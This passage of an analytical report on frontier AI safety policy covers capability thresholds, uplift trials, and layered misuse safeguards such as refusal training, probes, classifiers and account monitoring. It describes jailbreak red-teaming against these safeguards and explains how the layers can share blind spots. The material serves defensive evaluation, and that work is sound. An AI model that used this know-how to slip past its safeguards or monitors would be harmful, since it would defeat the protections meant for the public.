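A related complaint is that the frameworks contain few numerical limits. The Heron 3 example is a fairly good defence of leaving out a limit on expected deaths. Anthropic made a similar point about its safeguards in 2025, saying that a precise target was hard to set because whether AI could help individuals build such weapons was still uncertain and had not been established empirically.

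But this defence covers only estimates of how likely a harm is. A company can define how large a "severe" harm is without knowing how often such a harm will happen. OpenAI has done so, and Google and Meta could too. Meta does use some numbers in its tests. For example, a model that solves at least 75% of simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten tries at each, goes on to harder ones. But that threshold doesn't define how much financial loss Meta considers significant.

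Critics can also object that catastrophe thresholds leave out serious but smaller harms. An attack that killed 500 people and did $5 billion in damage would be among the worst terrorist attacks in history, yet it would fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says it set the level high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures cover many lesser harms. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it is less reassuring if the strongest safeguards depend on the threshold.

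Anthropic has also narrowed the wording of its lower weapons threshold. In version 2.2, the threshold covered help for people with basic technical backgrounds who wanted to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with no minimum size of harm. The current version covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Read literally, the threshold no longer covers help with a weapon that could kill 20 people.

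Other developers have moved in the opposite direction. Google's Tracked Capability Level covers smaller attacks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets its limit for severe risk far below the one in the Preparedness Framework. These additions suggest that the companies, or the lawmakers who regulate them, accept part of the objection. The gap in coverage of smaller attacks is wider in cybersecurity, where Google has no equivalent of its lower level for biological weapons.

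The most damaging charge is that companies revise thresholds as their models get close to them. The best evidence for this comes from thresholds for AI research rather than weapons. Anthropic used to have a threshold at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy. The table in version 3.1, from April, sets a much higher threshold for automated research. Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has sped up dramatically. The table also covers sabotage by AI systems, so Anthropic kept some protection against the danger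 that the old threshold was partly meant to address.

Companies can fairly reply that they learn most about a threshold when a model approaches it. A distinction that looked clear two years earlier may turn out not to separate dangerous models from safe ones, and a rule that nobody could change would preserve its original mistakes. Revisions can also make a threshold stricter. In its April 2026 version, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard for its thresholds, so a model now reaches them more easily. But Meta also softened the measures that follow, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the Critical level and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at the High level.

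Meta's revision both lowered the threshold and weakened the consequence of reaching it, so someone who looked at only one of these changes would misjudge the revision. Readers can check for both kinds of change when a company publishes changelogs or marked-up versions, as Anthropic does for most of its revisions. These documents don't show whether the company would have changed the text if its next model had been weaker. A company could address much of the suspicion that it revised the text to suit its next model by judging that model under both the old and the new wording and publishing both results. If the results differed, the company would have to defend the revision in light of its effect on that model.

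## Judging whether a model has reached that level

A capability threshold describes how much a model would help an attacker. Developers can't measure this directly without staging an attack, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. Automated benchmarks cost the least and usually provide the weakest evidence. Probing by experts is usually better, and controlled trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't, are usually the best.

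### Automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One of the hardest is the Virology Capabilities Test from the nonprofit SecureBio, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists average 22% on it. Astra scored 56%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

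Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such a test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous because benchmarks leave out much of the real work. Benchmarks were therefore most useful while models did badly on them. By the time Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it considered the virology test saturated, meaning that the test no longer separated worrying models from others. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts.

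A low score may be misleading if the developer fails to draw out what the model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. The prompts may be poor, the model may lack tools or time, or it may refuse to answer. OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound for this reason. One of its tests covers tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up from colleagues or by doing the work. Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But Astra had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the warning level. Developers can avoid the problem of refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they haven't trained to refuse.

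Scores can also be too high. Some of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4 were meant to measure long chains of reasoning about biological data, but the model could do very well by searching the literature or recalling what it had read in training. OpenAI retired a protein design test partly because early versions of Astra found a clue in the test's software. The name of one setting included "single_true", which revealed that only one of the five options was correct.

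### Probing by experts

An expert who talks with a model for hours can ask follow-up questions and notice problems that automatic marking misses. Astra's answer to one of SecureBio's biosecurity tests was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks. SecureBio's experts then read the answer and raised concerns about its efficiency and reliability, so SecureBio was unsure whether the approach would work in practice.

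For Opus 4, Anthropic had a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spend two days exploring whether the model could help experts develop new biological threats. The test had no pass mark. The specialist concluded in a report that the model gave some uplift in at least one place but was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, and was unlikely to help experts to a seriously worrying degree.

When one expert tests a model, the result depends heavily on that person's judgement. The expert can show that the model has a dangerous ability, but not how much it would help a typical non-expert. Experts know which questions to ask and which answers are wrong, while a novice might follow a bad answer for weeks.

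### Trials with and without the model

A controlled trial measures uplift more directly. One group does a task with the model, another does it with ordinary tools, and the researchers compare the results. Anthropic uses the internet as its baseline because it is the most accessible alternative.

The main biology trials of 2025 and 2026 differ mostly in what they asked people to do. Three asked for written plans for a hypothetical attack. Anthropic ran one before it released Opus 4. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger one at Amazon, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a small trial of Beam. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*,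 gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a real laboratory.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison group had | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8 to 10, with up to two days | Basic internet resources | "Notable" uplift in written plans, as Zhang and colleagues describe it | Very small groups |
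| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, 139 of them in biology | Internet search | No material uplift in biology; material uplift in radiological planning | Experts estimated whether plans would work; nobody tried them |
| Reflection | A small number of novices | Another AI model, Kimi K3 | One input to Reflection's judgement of marginal risk | Not statistically significant; one pathogen |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Internet without AI | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87 |
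| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, over eight weeks | Internet without AI | 5.2% completed the core laboratory tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 |

In the Opus 4 trial, the assisted group used a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). With so few people in each group, one or two strong participants could change the average considerably. The scale is also hard to interpret. Anthropic associated significant additional risk with a fivefold improvement over the internet group, which scored 25%. Ho and Berg pointed out that this would require a score of 125%, which is possible only if the scale goes above 100%. Anthropic had not published the scale or the grading rubric.

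Anthropic later ran a trial for Claude Mythos Preview in which participants worked on a virology task. *Section 2*, a web summary of that model's safety tests, reports that participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Mean scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. These results suggest that newer models help more with planning, but the summary gives no margins of error.

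Amazon's trial shows why a comparison group matters. In biology, experts found instruction at the level of an experienced teacher with a PhD in 19% of the cases they judged. Yet the plans people wrote with the model were not materially better than those they wrote with a search engine. Before collecting data, Gupta and colleagues had defined material uplift as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. The model met this standard only for radiological weapons. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its content filters, and the revised model no longer exceeded the limits.

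Reflection's trial compares how much Beam and Kimi K3 help novices. If both helped a great deal, the trial would find almost no difference between them, which would be evidence of low marginal risk but not of low uplift.

### From the computer to the laboratory

The largest effect in the table comes from work done entirely on a computer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of questions for which the researchers had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, so the participants weren't getting the most out of them. This is another form of weak elicitation, so a trial may underestimate what people will achieve with more practice.

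The laboratory trial gave a much less dramatic result. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on tasks that represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

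With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They later calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI. Combining all five laboratory tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, with a higher completion rate than those without it at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

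The result surprised people who had studied the question. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report the forecast as 27% of people succeeding with AI and 12% without it. METR (2026) reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the outcome.

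Hong and colleagues offer some explanations for the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two studies that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That seems right, but the studies used different tasks, so the ratio between 4.16 and 1.4 doesn't measure the difference in uplift.

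The laboratory trial could overestimate or underestimate what real attackers can do. Participants had a working laboratory and the necessary materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and their work was split into separate tasks. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home, while a determined attacker might persist much longer. The trial also tested only novices. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

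Large trials are also slow and expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year to organise and run. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests.

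### The "cannot rule out" rule

Developers often have to decide while the evidence is still ambiguous. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, a developer treats a model as past a threshold unless it can show otherwise. Anthropic's earlier policy followed this rule, requiring stricter protections unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

As with Heron 2, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Suppose a developer regards a doubling of a novice's chance of success as significant help. The laboratory trial's interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and 2, so a person who had to prove that the model was dangerous would fail, and so would a person who had to prove that it was below the threshold.

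### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which added stronger measures against misuse for weapons and against theft of the model's weights. The company had released all its earlier models under a lower standard, ASL-2. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says the company began preparing the change because it expected near-future models to be increasingly likely to reach the threshold.

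Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had reached that level. The test results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, the model did substantially better than Sonnet 3.7, which increased Anthropic's concern. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on only 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of the warning level of 27. Anthropic also thought the marking of that test was unreliable. Given these results and the uplift trial, the company could not clearly exclude the risk. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but that "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

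The rule still allowed Anthropic to conclude that a model fell below a given threshold. The company ruled out the need for protections beyond ASL-3, and it judged that Claude Sonnet 4, tested alongside Opus 4, was still below its warning level on the virology tasks.

Anthropic presented the ASL-3 decision as provisional and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The tests didn't settle the matter, and in February 2026 Anthropic described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. In July 2026 Anthropic treated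 Claude Opus 5 as capable of helping with non-novel weapons and kept ASL-3 protections in place.

OpenAI is in much the same position in biology. Astra exceeded the warning levels on three of four tests for the High threshold, but OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because they may be saturated. It treats the model as High "precautionarily" and says laboratory trials may change this conclusion.

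### Astra

OpenAI took less than four weeks to move from doubt to a finding about Astra's cyber capability. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. In response, OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that the company had told the administration it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

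On September 1, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold. The simplest evidence was its score of 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and tests how far it gets in turning each into a working attack.

OpenAI suspected that the score was too high, because Astra might have learned about these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's launch materials gave Astra 39.0% on this test and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from ExploitBench, which counts a model's best results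 over five attempts. But memory can't easily explain Astra's large lead on the new test. Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws during this test.

The expert-led tests were closer to what the threshold describes. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, then watched for safety problems without offering any ideas. The targets were a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened with added defences against attack. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections. The specialists then found that this version lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

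An outside test by the security firm Irregular was less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's results may differ partly because it let Astra work for many hours with up to 64 helper agents. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* still concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

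One route to the Critical threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's tests are strong evidence that Astra can break into some hardened systems but weaker evidence that it can break into many, and OpenAI had to judge whether it met that requirement. Even so, the case that Astra reached its threshold is much stronger than the case that Opus 4 reached its own.

Part of the reason is that cyber tests can be much more realistic. A laboratory can run an attack on a copy of a real browser without hurting anyone and see whether it works. In biology, researchers have to infer the danger from written plans and stand-in tasks. Expert-led tests may therefore be the best evidence available in cybersecurity, even without a comparison group, because the threshold concerns what the model can do on its own.

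### Precaution on thin evidence

The obvious objection to the "cannot rule out" rule is that it requires safeguards that slow down or block some legitimate work and may have no benefit. In the Active Site trial, AI did not significantly increase the number of novices who finished the core tasks, even though the models included Opus 4 without its safety classifiers. A critic could reasonably say that, on the best later evidence, Anthropic imposed the ASL-3 protections to prevent help that was modest at most.

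But Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, before the trial began. The result would not have ruled out the danger anyway, because the trial lasted eight weeks and the company's threat model allowed attackers up to a year. Ho and Berg thought in June 2025 that existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still judged the activation largely justified, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible and could not rule it out.

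How plausible the danger has to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose the developer of Heron 3, the invented model discussed earlier, could add safeguards for six months while it waits for a better trial. The safeguards would cost the company and its users $50 million, but would prevent expected harm worth $1 billion if the model is past the threshold. They are worth adding if the chance that it is exceeds 5%. If the chance were 1%, they would not be worth adding, even though nobody could rule the danger out. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said in its announcement how likely the danger had to be, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the rule is in practice.

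The rule also affects how carefully companies test. If a company needs stricter safeguards only after someone proves that a model is dangerous, weak tests make it easier to release the model without paying for those safeguards. Requiring the company to show that the model is below the threshold gives it a reason to pay for better tests, because weak ones can't show this.

Companies also have a practical reason to act early. METR notes that recent classifiers for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that started building them only after a trial had found significant uplift would have to delay its next model or release it without tested protection. Using safeguards early also gives the company time to reduce how many harmless requests they block.

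A more serious objection is that the precaution may never end. Once models score near the maximum on the quick tests, a developer can't use those tests to rule out danger in any later model, and the models in a large trial are usually out of date by the time the results are ready. The threshold then no longer distinguishes between models, and temporary protections become permanent by default. Developers could reduce this problem by stating in advance which trial result would lead them to relax the safeguards, much as Amazon defined material uplift before its study. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its own uncertainty weakens its case that other companies should adopt the same protections.

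METR's proposal to rely on quick tests between large trials works only if the developer can correct a mistake. With a hosted model, a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A developer can't undo an open-weight release, so it needs much stronger evidence beforehand that the model is below the threshold.

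## How strong the safeguards must be

A developer that treats a model as past a capability threshold must show that its safeguards are strong enough for release. Capability tests measure what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards, and safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past them.

### What the frameworks demand

OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" test, Google's safety case and Meta's release with mitigations do not specify an amount of risk, effort or time. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, did not either. It required the company to judge whether its measures were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. This makes it hard to say what would fail any of these standards.

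OpenAI was somewhat more specific for Astra, saying its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. If an attacker did either with the released model, the safeguards would clearly have failed, but the harm might already have happened. A useful standard must also define a kind of failure that testers can observe before release.

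Anthropic stated a standard for Fable 5's safeguards in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said it did not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust, but did expect them to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

Developers must also decide what counts as breaking the safeguards. A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to complete one harmful task, while a universal jailbreak works across most or all of them. OpenAI considers how much prohibited help a jailbreak makes available, and then how much of the model's ability remains. A jailbreak that makes the model much worse at hacking gives attackers little help, even if the model stops refusing.

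A standard that outsiders could check would combine these points. The developer of Heron 3, the invented model from earlier, might say it will not release the model if five specialists can get it to complete an attack on a hardened target within two weeks. This may be the wrong limit, but it would be clear to everyone whether the model had failed.

### The layers in order

The innermost layer is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI tested this layer of Astra with the other production safeguards turned off, using prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, compared with 5.8% for Sol.

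These prompts favour Astra in the comparison, because the attacker models generated them to defeat its predecessors. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data. A refusal rate of 91.5% alone would still be weak protection. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also runs tests that a model passes only by withstanding every attempt in a series, and Astra did better than earlier models on these too.

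The next layer consists of classifiers, often called probes, that run on the model's internal activity. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they need little computing power, barely delay the answer and may detect a problem even when the text looks harmless. But developers generally have to retrain them for each new model, and they may miss unfamiliar or complicated cases. A probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic for cyber misuse. In higher-risk uses of Astra, a similar classifier can pause an answer while a separate check decides whether to block it.

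Classifiers that read text cost more to run, so developers often reserve the most thorough ones for suspicious traffic. Fable 5's probe passes such traffic to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. With Astra, fast classifiers pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model then identifies what kind of threat, if any, the reply poses. This arrangement saves money, but the slower model can't block a conversation that the fast classifiers miss.

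Account-level restrictions apply to a person's behaviour over time. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may review it, monitor it more closely, suspend it or ban it. It can also make Astra refuse most dual-use cyber requests from that account. These restrictions can catch someone who splits a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests, unless they also split it across several accounts.

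The last layer is monitoring after the fact and rapid repair. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. This lets it look for new jailbreaks and for attacks that only become visible across many requests. OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme around the clock. Repair shortens how long a jailbreak works, but it comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer.

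### Why layers may fail together

Several imperfect layers give very strong protection if their failures are independent. Suppose Heron 3 has three layers, and each misses 1 attack in 10. If a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by the others more likely, the share of attacks that get past all three is

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000

Now suppose that 2 attacks in every 100 use a disguise that fools all three layers. Each layer still misses 1 attack in 10 overall, so testing each layer separately would give the same results as before. But slightly more than 2 in 100 attacks now get through, about 20 times as many. A fourth layer that the disguise also fools would hardly help.

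Even this figure is too optimistic, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. An attacker who discovers the disguise will use it for every later request and may share it with others.

Layers of safeguards are more likely to miss the same misuse if developers train them on the same examples. For biology, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers and later monitoring so that they are less likely to fail together.

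In pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, one layer of safeguards failed while another worked. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. Variants with the full production safeguards consistently refused the same task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request on the test even without the classifiers.

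The classifiers had made up for the missing refusals, as layers are supposed to do. But testing only the complete system would not have revealed that it was depending almost entirely on the classifiers for this task. Developers therefore need to test layers separately, to check for any that have stopped working, and together, to check for shared blind spots.

### The Constitutional Classifiers studies

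Fable 5's cyber safeguards follow a design that Anthropic developed in two studies. They measured how well this kind of system prevents misuse, how often it refuses ordinary requests, and how much computing it uses.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written "constitution" that described permitted and forbidden content. They used a language model to generate training examples of both from it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that defining both harmless and harmful content helps a classifier learn where the boundary lies. The researchers trained one classifier to check requests and another to check the model's reply as it was generated.

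In one test, 183 active participants tried to find a universal jailbreak that would make a protected prototype model answer ten forbidden questions in detail, for a reward of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The researchers tested a more usable version of the classifiers with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system online. In a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

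Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to close gaps in the earlier system and make it cheaper to run. Their main classifier reads each reply with the conversation before it, because a reply that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to more expensive ones. The full design, which also uses probes, cost one-fortieth as much to run as a single classifier that read every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, testers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

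The newer study shows that strong protection need not be expensive or block many users, at least when the forbidden subject is narrow. Anthropic had long used its classifiers to block a small set of questions about biological weapons. Fable 5's classifiers cover much more, including security work that Anthropic considers high-risk but often legitimate. At launch, Anthropic said only that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The study's low refusal rate may therefore not apply to Fable 5.

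### The evidence for Fable 5

Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had several groups attack the model's cyber safeguards. It mostly used tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failed attack would be evidence of strong safeguards rather than a weak model.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two task-specific ones |
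| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful requests, then some multi-step work; no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days on one approach and about five on another | One successful attack on Firefox, and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
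| 10a Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No success |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of short tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. However, people spent most of those hours attacking Opus 4.8, with the same text classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, because each model needs its own.

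The bounty participants also worked under limits that a real attacker might not face. They had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. They made 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each, which suggests that many attempts were brief.

AISI's result is less reassuring. Its testers got harmful answers from Fable 5 within hours, and about two days later they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. When Anthropic released the model, they were still testing and working on changes that might let them complete whole tasks. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

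Anthropic had expected the safeguards to hold for several days of expert attack. By the time of release, AISI had no reliable way to complete long tasks, though it could sometimes get several harmful steps, which may count as breaking the safeguards. Trajectory Labs' attack on Firefox took five days to adapt to the launch version, which is close to the limit Anthropic set. On this evidence, the safeguards probably met the standard, but not by much.

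Later evidence about this family of models is limited but fairly favourable. After the June suspension, Anthropic described the reported behaviour as a borderline case that exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. It has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That model is better at cyber tasks, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin by setting its classifiers to block more requests that are probably harmless.

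### The evidence for Astra

OpenAI also tested attacks on Astra with the model's safeguards switched on. Its automated attackers often had an advantage over outsiders because they could see the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. For one part of this testing, just running Astra took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip.

Previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, the benchmark on which Astra had scored 100%. But a search for new jailbreaks found some that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and continued testing. Four private red-teaming companies, which could see feedback on blocks at different stages of the system, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

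This search gives better evidence about the safeguards than a bounty in which outsiders can see only the model's replies, because testers who know why an attack failed can improve it faster. But OpenAI didn't give the number of new jailbreaks in its account of the search. Few may remain if it found ten in the first week and none in the last, but there are probably many more if it was still finding several a week when it stopped.

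The evidence in biology is more mixed. In SecureBio's tests, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its answers to the rest, roughly one in six, may vary greatly in how dangerous they are, so that share isn't a rate of successful misuse. Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

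Other figures are even less informative to an outsider. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The increase could come from better detection or from a classifier that simply blocks more activity of every kind.

An attacker who got past the cyber safeguards could gain a great deal. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI disabled these safeguards and had both models attack a simulated company network. Security reviewers had checked the network's design, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. Both models succeeded. The test didn't measure how hard either model is to jailbreak.

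### Slow and costly instead of impossible

OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built with deep learning, and Anthropic thinks preventing them completely is likely impossible. People can phrase a request in practically unlimited ways, and an attacker needs only one that works. Anthropic therefore aims to make the remaining jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

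Suppose a criminal group spends $50,000 finding a universal jailbreak for Heron 3. If the jailbreak keeps working for a year and the group uses it in 1,000 attacks, the jailbreak costs $50 per attack. If the developer finds and fixes it after five attacks, it costs $10,000 per attack, and the group might do better with other tools. The strength of the safeguards therefore depends on how long a jailbreak takes to find and how long it keeps working. Red-teaming before release mostly measures the first.

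This approach is most convincing when an attacker needs help many times. OpenAI is less concerned about a single harmful answer in biology because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps. Each request gives a classifier or an account review another chance to catch the attacker. Anthropic similarly concentrated its cyber classifiers' training data on long tasks because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse.

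The case for relying on expensive jailbreaks and quick repairs is much weaker when an attacker needs to succeed only once. OpenAI's list of catastrophic scenarios includes an exploit that could spread by itself through a widely used system. An attacker would need the jailbreak only until the exploit was ready, and repairing the safeguards afterwards would not disable the exploit. A high price also won't deter a government or a rich criminal group. For these attacks, the developer has to show that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to find a jailbreak, or else keep the dangerous ability out of the general release.

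### What failed attack hours prove

If attackers spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the result rules out, by the usual statistical standard, a success rate higher than about one in 333 hours. This assumes that every hour of attack has the same small chance of success. At an average of one universal jailbreak every 333 hours, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. The result does not rule out a rate of one in 500 hours, so it does not prove that finding a universal jailbreak takes longer than 1,000 hours.

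Ten people each working 40 hours a week put in 400 hours, so the result is compatible with such a team finding a jailbreak in less than a week, on average. Ten times as many hours without a jailbreak would lower the highest plausible rate of finding one by a factor of ten.

On the same assumption, the 3,000 hours of failed attacks in the Constitutional Classifiers tests rule out a rate above about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The public then found one in about 3,700 hours, which is consistent with that limit. The comparison is rough because the two groups attacked different versions, but nobody should have taken the first group's failure to mean that no jailbreak existed.

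Some hours of attack also test safeguards much more than others. AISI's specialists appear to have got further in two or three days than bounty participants did in about 1,000 hours. If a jailbreak takes one person 200 hours of continuous work, a thousand people who try for an hour each may never find it. The bounty's total hours would then look reassuring even though it hadn't tested the kind of attack that matters most.

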